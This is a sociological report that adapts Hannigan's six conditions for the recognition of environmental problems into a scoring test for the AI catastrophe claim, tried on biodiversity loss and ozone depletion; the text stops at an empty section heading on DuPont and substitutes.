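# Testing AI risk against the conditions under which environmental problems gained recognition

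## How an environmental danger becomes a public problem

Environmental sociology is the study of how human societies and their natural surroundings affect each other. Part of it concerns why some environmental dangers become public problems, with news coverage, campaigns, laws and treaties, while others just as serious remain the concern of a handful of specialists. John Hannigan, a sociologist at the University of Toronto, offered a widely cited explanation in his textbook *Environmental Sociology* (1995). In the second edition, from 2006, he set out six conditions that a claim about the environment has to meet: scientific authority, popularisers, media attention, dramatisation, economic incentives and an institutional sponsor. Hannigan had pollution and vanishing species in mind, but little in the list is specific to the environment. It can also be applied to other warnings, including the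 claim that advanced AI could escape human control, or that people could misuse it, with mass death or human extinction as the result. The list helps to judge whether such a claim could succeed as a public problem, but not whether the danger is real.

Public concern about environmental problems often does not match the physical damage. Dunlap, Lutzenhiser and Rosa observe in *Understanding Environmental Problems* that pollution in past decades sometimes reached severe levels without worrying many people, and attention to air pollution has since risen and fallen while the measured levels barely changed. Hannigan gives the example of sewage, which many Canadian cities let run untreated into rivers and bays with hardly any press coverage. The head of an environmental law group once compared the daily volume to thirty-two oil tankers the size of the Exxon Valdez. The economist Anthony Downs described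 an "issue-attention cycle", in which alarmed discovery gives way to a sense of the costs and then to fading interest. *Discovering the world's most endangered great whale species did not advance an issue-attention cycle in news media* (2025) reports that this cycle never began for Rice's whale.

More evidence does not always turn an environmental danger into a public problem. Payne-Sturges, Sangaramoorthy and Mittmann (2021), in *Framing Environmental Health Decision-Making*, studied three bills on the combined effects of many pollutants on the same communities, which Maryland legislators considered between 2014 and 2016. All three failed, although research on such effects was growing. After 35 interviews and six hours of recorded hearings, Payne-Sturges and colleagues gave more weight to how the parties framed the issue than to the missing data and tools that policy makers usually blame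 for slow progress. Framing here meant what the parties accepted as evidence, what they thought justice required and which authority they expected to act. With one state and three bills, the study cannot show that a better frame would have changed the votes, but it does show how a legislature can have such findings before it for three years without feeling bound to solve the problem.

### Problems as claims

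Until the 1970s most sociologists of social problems would have found these cases hard to explain. They thought plain facts about crime, divorce and mental illness made them problems, and saw their own job as measuring those facts and advising on the cure. Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse broke with this view in a 1973 article that defined social problems as "the activities of groups making assertions of grievances and claims". The groups complain to organisations and official bodies about conditions that Spector and Kitsuse call "putative", meaning supposed. On this definition a social problem begins when somebody complains. A sociologist of crime who adopts it studies who complains about crime, to whom, and how the police and the courts respond, instead of charting the crime rate. Sociologists still use the definition, and *Greenpeace and the online genetically modified food debate in the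 UK* (Price, 2022) starts from it.

This approach is called constructionism. Its basic unit is the claim, a public assertion that something is harmful and needs action, and the person or body that makes it is the claims-maker. The sociologist Joel Best divided claims into grounds (the alleged facts), warrants (the reasons to act on them) and conclusions (what to do). A claim can succeed on false grounds if the audience believes them, as *Analyzing the Social Construction of Media Claims* points out. Very different claims-makers can promote the same issue. In Japan, government officials, an informal circle of diplomats' and executives' wives, and a support group of young adults together made a public issue of children whose schooling had suffered while their parents worked abroad.

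Hannigan calls it a grave misrepresentation to say that constructionists think environmental problems are imaginary, and quotes the sociologist Steven Yearley's reply that "both valid and invalid social problem claims have to be constructed". People have to name, publicise and fight for a true warning, just as they do for a false one. *Being Constructive* (2001) likewise defends a mild constructionism against the charge of denial. White, in *Social Constructions of Environmental Problems*, accepts that objective harms exist but argues that successful mobilisation decides which of them reach the public.

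In the first edition, Hannigan took an "agnostic stance", a phrase Betts (1997) highlights in *Environmental Sociology*, a review of the book. Under this approach, sociologists study how a claim develops and leave its truth to others, chiefly because few sociologists have the training to check the chemistry or climatology. Betts thought this conceded too much. By 2006 the dispute between constructionists and their "realist" critics had cooled, and Hannigan dropped the book's subtitle, *A Social Constructionist Perspective*, to recognize the search for a synthesis. He also explained that agnostics need not give every claim equal weight. A sociologist could reasonably doubt the Raelians, a flying saucer cult, when they announced that they had cloned several people, but should give more credit to a warning of an influenza pandemic from prominent health officials, even though it too may prove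 wrong.

### Assembling, presenting and contesting a claim

Environmental problems differ from other social problems in ways that matter for the six conditions. Campaigners on most social problems persuade largely by moral argument, while those working on pesticides or global warming rely far more on scientific findings and describe harms with a more obvious physical basis. Ordinary people seldom have the expertise or instruments to discover harms such as ozone depletion for themselves. One exception was Love Canal in Niagara Falls, New York, where Lois Gibbs and her neighbours were the first to connect their illnesses with chemical waste that had lain under the neighbourhood for thirty years.

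Hannigan divides the work of claims-makers into three tasks. He adapted them from Carolyn Wiener's study of how alcoholism became a public issue and from William Solesbury's three tests, under which an environmental issue must command attention, claim legitimacy and invoke action.

| Task | Main forum | Main kind of proof | Role of the scientist | Typical pitfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling | Science | Scientific | Trend spotter | Unclear or ambiguous findings, conflicting evidence |
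| Presenting | Mass media | Moral | Communicator | Low visibility, declining novelty |
| Contesting | Politics | Legal | Applied policy analyst | Co-optation, issue fatigue, rival claims |

To assemble a claim, people have to name the problem, distinguish it from similar ones, establish its scientific or legal basis and work out who should deal with it. Research scientists tend to be bad at this because they are cautious, write in jargon and have little practice with journalists. An important finding may therefore go unused for decades until an organisation such as Greenpeace or an author who enjoys publicity picks it up. Some ideas also spread more easily than others, so a claim built around "extinction" has a much better chance of gaining attention than one built around "entropy".

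To present a claim to the public, claims-makers need coverage from editors, who choose stories for their novelty, importance and clarity. At this stage, persuasive proof is mostly moral. When the activist Brian Davies and others released photographs of hunters clubbing seal pups on the ice off Labrador, the technical data on seal herds and cod stocks immediately became irrelevant. Even after gaining publicity, claims-makers must separately establish legitimacy with government, scientists, the press and the public.

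Many claims get this far and no further. Contesting a claim means pressing it through legislatures and ministries, where an economic crisis can push it aside or an unfriendly official can send it back for more research. Others may also take over the issue in a tamer form. Hannigan cites the political scientist John Kingdon's observation that proposals survive when legislators believe they will work and find them compatible with their own values. Financial arguments tend to do better at this stage than moral ones. Environmental movements have been far more successful at getting their problems onto the political agenda than at getting their preferred policies adopted, especially when those policies would take resources from large companies or state agencies.

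### The six conditions

At the end of the same chapter, Hannigan lists the following "necessary factors for the successful construction of an environmental problem":

1. Scientific authority. The claim needs a confirming body of data from the physical or life sciences. Hannigan thinks success without it "virtually impossible", especially for global problems, whose very existence as problems depends on a new scientific idea.
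2. Popularisers. One or more people must turn research that would otherwise remain obscure into a claim that editors, journalists and politicians can use. Some, such as the biologists Edward Wilson and Paul Ehrlich, are working scientists. Others, such as the activist author Jeremy Rifkin, know the science at second hand.
3. Media attention. Journalists must cover the claim and frame it in the right way. Hannigan's running text has "real and important" at this point and his summary box has "novel and important", which is a substantial difference for anyone applying the condition, because an old danger can be both real and important and still not be news.
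4. Dramatisation. Claims-makers must express the problem in symbols and pictures, which compress a complicated argument into something that people grasp quickly and feel strongly about. Greenpeace did this with photographs of felled forest on Vancouver Island and the label "Brazil of the North".
5. Economic incentives. Somebody must visibly gain from action. The same action may cost somebody else money, and then the incentive brings sharp opposition along with support.
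6. An institutional sponsor. A lasting organisation should give the claim legitimacy and continuity, particularly once its supporters are seeking legislation. In international affairs, agencies and associations around the United Nations often do this.

Scientific authority and popularisers matter most while people are assembling a claim, media attention and dramatisation while they are presenting it, and incentives and sponsors while they are contesting it. Hannigan does not assign the conditions to stages this neatly, and a sponsor may well pay for the original research. He also words some conditions more strongly than others. For instance, he writes that dramatisation "must" happen but that there "should" be a sponsor.

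Later editions have kept the framework. The third edition of Hannigan's *Environmental Sociology*, from 2014, moves the chapter on the social construction of environmental problems from fifth place to third and keeps the long case study of biodiversity under its old title. The fourth edition, from 2022, also keeps the case study, and its publisher says it reconciles Hannigan's model of claims with a concern for environmental justice. The published contents of both editions list only chapter titles, so the 2006 edition is the one to cite for the exact wording of the six conditions.

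### How biodiversity loss met them

Biodiversity is the variety of ecosystems, species and genes. The word was unknown in the early 1970s, but by June 1992 biodiversity was one of the two main subjects, with global warming, at the United Nations environment summit in Rio de Janeiro. Hannigan devotes a chapter to this rise. He chose this success himself, so it does not test his six conditions, but it does give a good idea of what meeting each one involves.

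Surprisingly, the problem had weak empirical credentials, according to Betts's summary of Hannigan's view. Hannigan remarks that forecasts of extinction varied "not only widely, but also wildly". Some writers used a rate of one species a minute, or 525,600 a year. That is about ten times the usual figure and more than five hundred times the 1,000 a year that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) was giving when Hannigan revised his book. Of the roughly 1.4 million species known at the time of the summit, only five per cent were well known to biologists, who had drawn much of the theory of ecosystem diversity from small studies of ponds.

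Biologists still lent the claim their authority. By the 1980s, findings on forests, extinction and tropical biology were converging, and a new discipline, conservation biology, formed around them. Its professional society, founded in 1985, had almost 2,000 members within three years. Where data were lacking, advocates appealed to the precautionary principle, the rule that it is wisest to avoid needless damage while the facts are uncertain. The field also avoided the public quarrels among scientists that had marked the debates on acid rain and climate change. This history fits a little awkwardly with Hannigan's demand for a "confirming body of data", because in his own leading case the data confirmed rather little, and a profession that largely agreed and had the standing to be heard made up for the gap.

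The scientists who popularised biodiversity were unusually well placed. Wilson, a Harvard entomologist with a Pulitzer Prize, wrote the bestseller *The Diversity of Life*. Paul and Anne Ehrlich, already famous for their warnings about overpopulation, published *Extinction* in 1981 and argued on moral grounds that other species have a right to exist. Peter Raven, director of the Missouri Botanical Garden, lectured and testified before Congress. Wilson, Paul Ehrlich and Raven were old friends with good access to funds, and Wilson joked about a "rainforest mafia" of senior biologists. Walter Rosen, who worked for the National Academy of Sciences, introduced the word "biodiversity" at a forum he organised in Washington in September 1986. Wilson objected that it was too catchy and lacked dignity, but Rosen and his colleagues kept it because the public would remember it. The forum's closing panel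 was broadcast by teleconference to an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 people at more than a hundred universities and colleges.

Getting media attention for species loss and dramatising it took more effort, because it had no obvious villain and made no immediate difference to life in rich countries. Most of the threatened organisms were fungi, insects and bacteria, which attract little public sympathy, so campaigners used whales and gorillas to represent them. They also drew on public interest in Luis and Walter Alvarez's 1980 theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, describing the current losses as the greatest wave of extinction since then. In August 1988 the *New York Times* ran a satellite photograph of the Amazon with what looked like nearly 100,000 fires. The image was effective, though it was a composite of many separate pictures and some of the fires were in regrown forest. Hollywood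 followed with *Medicine Man*, in which Sean Connery finds a cure for cancer in the rainforest shortly before the bulldozers arrive. Hannigan's evidence for the media condition is looser than his evidence on the popularisers, because he relies on books, films and episodes like these and offers no count of news stories.

That film plot was close to the economic case. Walter Reid of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research body, calculated that a quarter of US prescriptions contained active ingredients extracted or derived from plants, and that sales of such drugs had grown from $4.5 billion in 1980 to an estimated $15.5 billion in 1990. The rosy periwinkle of Madagascar had already yielded a cancer treatment, and the forests might hold another, though nobody could promise it. The prospect gave drug companies a reason to care about tropical forests and gave the governments that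 owned them something to sell. In 1991 the drug company Merck signed an agreement with Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute, which admirers saw as a model for how a multinational could pay a poorer country for its genetic resources.

Biodiversity loss had many long-term sponsors. Campaigners first proposed an international convention on biological diversity in 1974, and serious planning began in 1983. The United Nations Environment Programme, the World Conservation Union and the World Resources Institute prepared a global strategy in time for the 1992 summit. By then USAID was spending about $100 million a year on biodiversity programmes. The proposal had to survive eighteen years of changes in government and fashion, and Hannigan credits this network with a momentum that single campaigning groups such as Greenpeace could not have produced. The new discipline also helped protect the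 claim from the decline in public attention that Downs's cycle describes, because its researchers kept publishing whether or not newspapers were interested.

At Rio, 153 countries signed the convention. The United States refused, apparently under pressure from biotechnology firms that did not want to pay royalties to, or share patents with, the countries that supplied their genetic material. The economic incentive had become a cost for one powerful group, much as Hannigan's fifth condition allows. Negotiators had already removed a plan for global lists of threatened species and important habitats, which would have specified what signatories had to do. The Indian activist Vandana Shiva and her allies among small farmers then attacked the convention because governments and conservation bodies had decided who owned seeds and plants without involving the people who had tended them.

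In Hannigan's account, biodiversity loss gained recognition partly because it grew out of the older, more familiar problem of endangered species, which supplied the emotional pull that the broader idea lacked. He adds that it was also an economic and political question, so people with no particular interest in wildlife had reasons to take part. Betts concludes from this account that a tie to social justice is important. Biodiversity loss had one through development and the rights of poorer countries. The controversy over bovine growth hormone, a drug that makes cows give more milk, had no such tie and never became a fully fledged environmental problem. Hannigan's six conditions include neither an older problem to build on nor a link to social justice.

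## Turning the six conditions into a test

Hannigan used his list to explain how environmental problems succeed. He gave examples of each condition but no rule for deciding when a claim meets it. According to the chapter's summary, problems do not rise and fall by any fixed, self-evident criteria. Hannigan holds that their progress depends on the efforts of scientists, industrialists, politicians, journalists and activists. This seems inconsistent with six "necessary factors", but the two ideas are compatible if the conditions describe how far a campaign has got by a certain date. Campaigners can recruit a sponsor or find a better picture, so a claim that fails the test one year may pass it later.

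### Fixing the claim, the arena and the date

The first step is to write down one claim and keep to it. This report tests the AI catastrophe claim, that AI could cause mass death or human extinction by escaping human control or through human misuse. Complaints about biased software, lost jobs, fraud or data centres' use of water and power are separate claims, with their own evidence, campaigners and beneficiaries.

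Different claims about AI risk are easy to mix up. *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026) calls the fear of extinction clearly exaggerated and the concern about bias evidence-based, yet its table of "moral panic" concerns includes job displacement and facial recognition that misidentifies people by race. Suppose a tester used research on bias to score scientific authority, and headlines about extinction to score media attention. Both scores might be accurate, but they would belong to different claims, so the total would not show how well either claim meets the six conditions.

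Campaigners sometimes have good reason to blur the boundary. *Beyond Case Studies* (Best, 2015) describes "domain expansion", in which advocates stretch the definition of an accepted problem to include something new. This is probably easier than arousing concern from nothing. If people already agree that child abuse is bad, advocates can present another harm to children as a form of it. With AI, campaigners may be pushed to shift their focus from catastrophe to more familiar harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and argues for a more concrete approach. If a campaign took this advice and won a law against AI-assisted fraud, the tester should count the law as a success for a claim about fraud, and credit it to the AI catastrophe claim only if it also deals with that danger.

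The tester should define the arena just as precisely. Hannigan cites a study by Kay Milton, which found that the British government resisted change on domestic pollution, including acid rain, but was more enterprising on global warming. "Britain" is therefore too broad, and the tester should name a legislature, a ministry or a set of treaty talks.

Marking each case as of a fixed date keeps later knowledge from affecting the marks. When Americans boycotted apples over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on the fruit, they relied on data that later proved weaker than it had seemed. A mark for scientific authority at the time of the boycott has to reflect what scientists were saying then.

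### Three levels of success

The next step is to define success. Solesbury set out his three tests in *The environmental agenda* (1976), an article on how situations become political issues and how governments respond to them or fail to. Turned into levels, the tests look like this:

- **Attention.** People outside the campaign spend time on the claim. A legislature holds a hearing on it, or many people name the danger in a poll.
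- **Legitimacy.** Governments, courts or international bodies accept that the danger deserves a response, even if they disagree about which one.
- **Action.** A government adopts a binding rule, a treaty or a lasting budget aimed at this danger, and not just at a tamer relative of it.

Hannigan reports the sociologist Sheldon Ungar's complaint that pollsters usually measure general environmental concern, producing results so vague that almost any green group can cite them in support. Polls on whether people worry about AI have the same fault, so the test needs polls about AI catastrophe specifically.

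Solesbury thought that campaigners could pursue the three tests in any order, so it is best to record the result of each separately. For example, Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that the UK changed its approach to governing AI after the release of new generative models in late 2022 and early 2023 set off fears of an "existential threat". This change is good evidence of legitimacy, but it is evidence of action only if binding rules or lasting spending followed.

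### Marking each condition

The tester then marks each condition 0 (absent), 1 (partial or contested) or 2 (met). The tester should be able to look up the indicator without knowing whether the claim gained recognition.

| Condition | Indicator | Example of a 0 | Example of a 1 | Example of a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific authority | Published findings and statements by scientific bodies | A suspicion with no data behind it | Findings exist, but qualified specialists openly dispute what they mean | Independent groups reach findings that agree, and a science academy endorses them |
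| Popularisers | Books, lectures and broadcasts for lay audiences | Specialists write only for one another | An author takes up the claim but reaches one narrow circle of readers | A well-known scientist writes a bestseller, as Wilson did on biodiversity |
| Media attention | Stories mainly about the claim, in a fixed list of outlets over twelve months | Hardly any stories, as with raw sewage in Canadian cities | A burst of stories around one event, or steady coverage that treats the claim as a curiosity | Coverage in most months that presents the danger as real and important |
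| Dramatisation | Images and phrases that people outside the campaign use | Only graphs and technical terms | Campaigners have an image, but nobody else uses it | Reporters use the image without explaining it, as with *Waldsterben* (forest die-back) in Germany |
| Economic incentives | Contracts, investments and public statements by those who would gain from action | Nobody can point to a gain | The gain is speculative, or those who would receive it stay silent | A firm puts money into it, as Merck did in Costa Rica |
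| Institutional sponsor | The staff, funds and official standing of organisations behind the claim | Volunteers who came together for one protest | A lasting organisation with little standing in government, or one that could soon drop the issue | An official body works on the claim for years, as the United Nations Environment Programme did on biodiversity |

Several of these choices are debatable. Media attention is the most difficult case, because it is one of Hannigan's conditions and attention is also the first level of success. Using the same headlines as evidence for both would guarantee a match. News stories therefore count only towards the condition, and hearings and polls only towards the level of success. For the same reason, a science academy's endorsement counts as scientific authority and not as legitimacy, although Hannigan's idea of legitimacy is wider.

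The mark for economic incentives counts only gains. Costs to other people also matter a great deal, but they belong in a separate note, because a tester who subtracts them has to guess how strong the opposition is and may well base that guess on whether the problem gained recognition. An image can earn a 2 for dramatisation even if it is inaccurate, as the composite photograph of the burning Amazon did.

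### What the marks can show

*Pathways leading to success and non-success*, an evaluation of a programme to promote physical activity, defines a necessary condition as one that is always present when the outcome is present. One successful claim with a 0 for dramatisation would therefore refute Hannigan on that condition. A failed claim with a 0 fits his list but is only weak support for it, since the claim might have failed for some other reason.

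The list does not imply that meeting all six conditions guarantees success, so a claim with six 2s could still fail. The test can therefore give a firm prediction only of failure. If Hannigan is right, a claim with a 0 will not succeed until that mark changes.

This is also why the useful result is the whole row of marks, especially the lowest, and not their total. A claim with five 2s and a 0 would total 10 out of 12, and one with six 1s would total only 6, but on Hannigan's reasoning the second might succeed and the first cannot as it stands.

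Biodiversity loss, at the time of the Rio summit in June 1992, shows that the test's result can depend on how a 1 is counted. It scores 2 for popularisers, dramatisation, incentives and sponsors. Its media score stays open because Hannigan does not count news stories. It scores only 1 for scientific authority, Hannigan's first condition, because extinction estimates varied wildly. The claim still reached all three levels, though with a weakened convention, so Hannigan's own favourite case refutes his first condition unless a 1 counts as meeting it.

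The sensible course is to work out the result both ways and report any difference. Researchers who use qualitative comparative analysis, a method for comparing combinations of factors across a modest number of cases, do much the same. In *Using qualitative comparative analysis in a systematic review of a complex intervention*, the reviewers first counted a programme as long if it lasted at least twelve weeks, then lowered the threshold to six. They also varied the required hours of contact, and some of their findings changed.

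The method's users are also less strict about exceptions. *Increasing medication assisted treatment in rural primary care practice* puts the usual standard for necessity at a consistency score of at least 0.9 out of 1, which for yes-or-no factors means that at least nine in ten successes had the factor. That tolerance makes sense when a few marks are likely to be wrong. But with only three or four successes, a single exception brings the score below 0.9, so the tester has to recheck the mark.

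There are too few cases for statistics to show which conditions matter most. Six yes-or-no conditions allow 64 combinations, and marks of 0, 1 and 2 raise the number to 729. Sociologists have studied only a handful of environmental claims closely enough to mark them. Even a dozen, each with a different combination, would leave 52 of the 64 without an example. A simple weighted score would need seven numbers, one for each condition and one for the starting level, and with fewer than seven cases many sets of weights would fit equally well. *Using qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) in systematic reviews of complex interventions* calls this the "small N-many variables" situation and gives the comparison of nation states as the classic example.

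### How the test goes wrong

Dion (2011) argues in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, the Portuguese version of a 1998 article, that the usual rule against choosing cases by their outcome is too strict for testing necessary conditions. Only a success that lacked the condition can refute the claim that it is necessary, so successes are the right cases to examine. A few of them can be quite persuasive. Suppose a tester gives even odds to two hypotheses, that every success needs a populariser and that only half of successes have one. If five successes in a row have a populariser, the odds in favour of the first hypothesis become 32 to 1, a probability of about 97 per cent. If the rival hypothesis is instead that nine in ten successes have a populariser, the same five cases raise the probability of the first to only about 63 per cent. Both figures assume that nobody picked the five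 cases because they had a populariser.

The test needs stalled claims as well as successful ones, because successes alone cannot show whether a condition separates the two. If every stalled claim also had a populariser, then having one might be necessary for success but would not distinguish successes from failures. Stalled claims are hard to sample fairly. Sociologists are unlikely to notice a claim that no journalist covered, so the stalled claims in the literature probably had more media attention than most stalled claims.

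Another mistake is to infer the conditions from the outcome. Almost any treaty benefits somebody, so a tester who knows that a treaty exists can easily conclude that the condition of somebody gaining from it was met. This is a risk with any finished case, such as ozone depletion, because the tester already knows the outcome. The best available protection is to use only documents from before the treaty and to record the source of each mark so that somebody else can check it. The AI catastrophe claim has an advantage here because nobody yet knows its outcome.

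Heavy media coverage can result from a problem's recognition as well as cause it. Newspapers report a hearing, and legislators read the reports and call another. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) collects headlines about AI catastrophe, including one reporting that Anthropic, a leading AI company, warned of "existential risks to humanity" in a filing. The filing prompted that story, so the story counts as coverage but is poor evidence that coverage led to the filing. Counting only stories from the twelve months before a hearing or law reduces this problem, though earlier hearings may have prompted some of those stories.

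### Competition for attention

Hannigan's list applies to one claim at a time. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The rise and fall of social problems*, start from the competition among claims and treat public attention as a scarce resource. Newspapers, legislatures and other public arenas each have a limited "carrying capacity" because a front page holds a few stories and a committee has a few free days. Problems compete for these places, and promoters have to supply fresh drama to keep them. Because the arenas are linked, a problem's success in one can help it succeed in another, as with the hearings and the headlines.

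Geels and Penna, quoted in the blog post *Celebrity status*, summarise the resulting hierarchy. A few problems gain celebrity status. More get some attention, which professionals, activists and interest groups work to maintain, but most stay marginal.

On this model, a claim could meet all six conditions and still fail because a war or a recession filled the news that year, while a weaker claim might succeed in a quiet year. Hannigan knew the model and used it to describe how claims-makers compete for notice, but none of his six conditions covers this competition. A tester can account for it by listing, next to the marks, the main problems competing for attention in the same arena at the same date. The need for fresh drama also affects the marks, since an image that reporters have stopped using should no longer earn a 2.

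Present-day AI harms belong on the list of rivals. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* argues that talk of catastrophe obscures conflicts over electricity, water, labour and surveillance. If so, attention to either set of problems would reduce attention to the other. Under Hilgartner and Bosk's idea of feedback, each could also draw attention to the other, because a reporter who takes up AI to cover one issue may go on to cover another. Their model does not settle which effect is stronger, and the answer may differ between a newspaper and a legislature.

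### The nearest studies of AI

Nobody appears to have applied Hannigan's list to AI in published work. The marks for the AI catastrophe claim are therefore judgements made for this report, and someone else with the same evidence could reasonably set several of them a point higher or lower.

Other scholars have studied the claim with related methods. The closest work is *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, a talk by Vassilis Galanos, a researcher at Edinburgh College of Art. It draws on an approach from the sociology of technology that looks at how groups with different interests interpret the same technology until one interpretation prevails. The groups range from "singularitarians", who expect machines to surpass humanity, to people mainly worried about jobs. Galanos argues that the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk popularised doomsday scenarios and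 influenced policy debate between 2014 and 2018, though they had little or no experience of programming AI.

Galanos also describes a split among the experts. Researchers in symbolic AI, who build systems from explicit rules, remembered the "AI winters" when funding collapsed, and they often criticised talk of existential risk. Those who worked on neural networks had long avoided the label "AI". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, later embraced the label and became a prominent commentator on the danger. Galanos considers this change instrumental in making neural networks synonymous with AI.

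This history complicates two of the marks. A tester has to say which scientists count as authorities on AI, because the branches of the field have disagreed about the danger. Hinton could count as both an authority and a populariser, so the two marks need separate evidence, with research and expert assessments used for the first and work aimed at the public for the second.

The other studies cover narrower ground. In *Talking existential risk into being*, Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024) examine what they call the Existential Threat Argument, that AI surpassing human intelligence is possible and could lead to extinction if nobody controls it. They use the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's standards of truth, truthfulness and rightness. They fix their claim at the outset, as this test requires, but their version leaves out deliberate misuse. Joel Best and Brian Monahan covered a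 wider range of claims in W. W. Norton's November 2025 workshop *Problem or Panacea?*, where they applied the framework from their textbook to hopeful and fearful forecasts about AI together.

The nearest study for the media condition is Horváthová's (2025) master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*. It analyses how UK news articles portray AI as an existential risk, whose voices dominate and whose are missing. Horváthová chose articles from significant moments in the debate. That suits a close reading of how journalists frame the danger, but scoring media attention also requires counting articles from ordinary months.

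## Trying the test on ozone depletion and climate change

Ozone depletion and climate change make a good first trial because the problems are so similar. In both, gases released in one place spread through the whole atmosphere and stay there for decades, so no country can stop the damage alone. Governments agreed to binding cuts in ozone-destroying gases thirteen years after the first scientific paper to identify them as a threat. Scientists have studied carbon dioxide and the climate since the nineteenth century, but no treaty has had a comparable effect on emissions. If Hannigan's six conditions explain success, the two claims should score differently on at least one of them.

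All the marks here use the US federal government as the arena. The United States accounted for nearly half of the world's use of ozone-destroying gases in the mid-1970s and was for many years the largest emitter of greenhouse gases, so neither claim could make much progress without it. The dates for ozone are early 1977, just before Congress gave the government power to regulate the gases, and early September 1987, just before the treaty conference in Montreal. The dates for climate change are the end of 1986, before the subject was famous, and early December 1997, as the Kyoto conference began. Nearly all the evidence comes from histories that scholars and participants wrote afterwards, so hindsight may have made the claim that won look stronger than it was.

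### Spray cans, 1974 to 1978

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine atoms, which would destroy ozone in a chain reaction. Nobody had yet measured any such loss. At first only some Californian newspapers took an interest, according to Hannigan. Wider coverage came later, once people had heard that other gases in spray cans, notably vinyl chloride, might cause skin cancer.

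Molina and Rowland popularised their work themselves. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), a history by people who took part in replacing the gases, describes a press conference that the two chemists held with help from an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council. They warned that a 10 per cent loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and they called for a boycott of CFC hairsprays and deodorants. Manufacturers replied with full-page newspaper advertisements that questioned the science, and the trade magazine *Aerosol Age* suggested that the pair were Soviet agents. An executive of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative".

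American consumers sided with the chemists and soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Sunstein. Oregon and a few cities passed bans. SC Johnson and then Gillette split from the rest of their industry, selling sprays without CFCs and advertising against those that had them. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that might "reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer, and in 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs in non-essential sprays. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also passed bans, but most of Europe did not.

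Hannigan writes that ozone depletion could not arouse widespread concern until people pictured it as a hole over the Antarctic. The American boycott of aerosol sprays contradicts him, because it happened ten years before anybody spoke of a hole. Campaigners in the 1970s had only a weaker image, which Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, compares to a fabric wearing threadbare. But they could warn of skin cancer, which frightened people, and blame aerosol sprays, which people could easily do without.

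### The hole and the treaty, 1985 to 1987

The American success almost did not last. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, was wary of new restrictions. In 1982 US delegates to the international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then. The government changed course in 1983 and began asking other countries to copy the American ban. In March 1985 thirty-four countries agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate in research and share information. CFCs appeared only in an annex listing substances that might affect the ozone layer.

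Two months later scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply every spring since at least 1981. Between 1957 and 1984 it had dropped by about 40 per cent. Japanese researchers had published the first report of this seasonal loss the year before, but they did not see how important it was and made no effort to tell policy makers. Joseph Farman, of the British team, quickly arranged news conferences and blamed CFCs, although the paper could not prove that they were the cause. This is a striking case of similar findings with and without a populariser, but it is not a controlled experiment, because the two reports were not identical.

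NASA's colour-coded maps of its satellite readings showed the thinned ozone as a rough circle around the South Pole. The name "ozone hole" caught on at once, although some ozone remained there. Nobody had predicted the hole. By 1987 it had grown to the size of the United States, and Andersen and colleagues' chronology of these years records many protests: seventy-nine environmental groups demanded an end to CFCs within ten years, and schoolchildren confronted McDonald's over its foam packaging.

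In 1986 NASA and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, concluded in a detailed assessment that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone. The Senate voted 80 to 2 in 1987 to ask Reagan to seek an immediate freeze on the chemicals, a prompt cut of at least half and eventually their virtual elimination. On 16 September 1987 twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1998 and a freeze from 1992 on halons, a related group of gases. It restricted trade with countries that did not join, and allowed developing countries to keep increasing their use for ten years. Sunstein calls the cut "dramatic", while Andersen and colleagues call the first controls "meagre". The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in March 1988.

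### Regulation before the evidence

That same month, six months after Montreal, a NASA panel on ozone trends published its findings. Hannigan treats this 1988 report as the moment when ozone depletion gained legitimacy, because it gave "hard evidence for the first time" against CFCs. Sunstein also reads it as confirming that CFCs were the main cause of the hole, but he mistakenly lists it among the findings that prepared the way for the Montreal negotiations, which had already ended. Grundmann, however, holds that the panel agreed that ozone was declining worldwide but not on why.

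On any of these readings, regulation twice came before the evidence that was supposed to justify it. In 1977 and 1978, Congress and the agencies acted on a theory, without any measured loss of ozone. The governments at Montreal had a measured loss over Antarctica, but its cause was not settled. Grundmann uses this history to argue against what he calls the linear model, the belief that knowledge leads naturally to policy once scientists agree. Several of the best-known histories of the treaty explain it this way.

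Scientific authority therefore scores 1 on both dates. In early 1977 much of the new research supported Molina and Rowland, but it could not show that the damage had begun, and industry disputed it. The NASA and WMO assessment could justify a 2 for September 1987 on a generous reading, but the cause of the hole was still unsettled and some European governments still called the science speculative. Biodiversity loss also scored 1 when it succeeded at Rio, so Hannigan's demand for a "confirming body of data" looks too strong. These claims succeeded when specialists found the mechanism credible and reputable scientists were willing to defend it in public. Delay also looked dangerous, because some CFCs last for a century or more.

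Hannigan can reasonably be defended on the grounds that the 1987 cuts were only partial, and that governments did not agree to eliminate CFCs until the 1990 London meeting, when the stronger evidence was available. Perhaps campaigners can win a first, limited measure with contested science but need firmer findings for a complete ban. Even so, Montreal meets the definition of action used here, since it was a binding treaty aimed at the danger.

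### DuPont, substitutes and equal rules abroad

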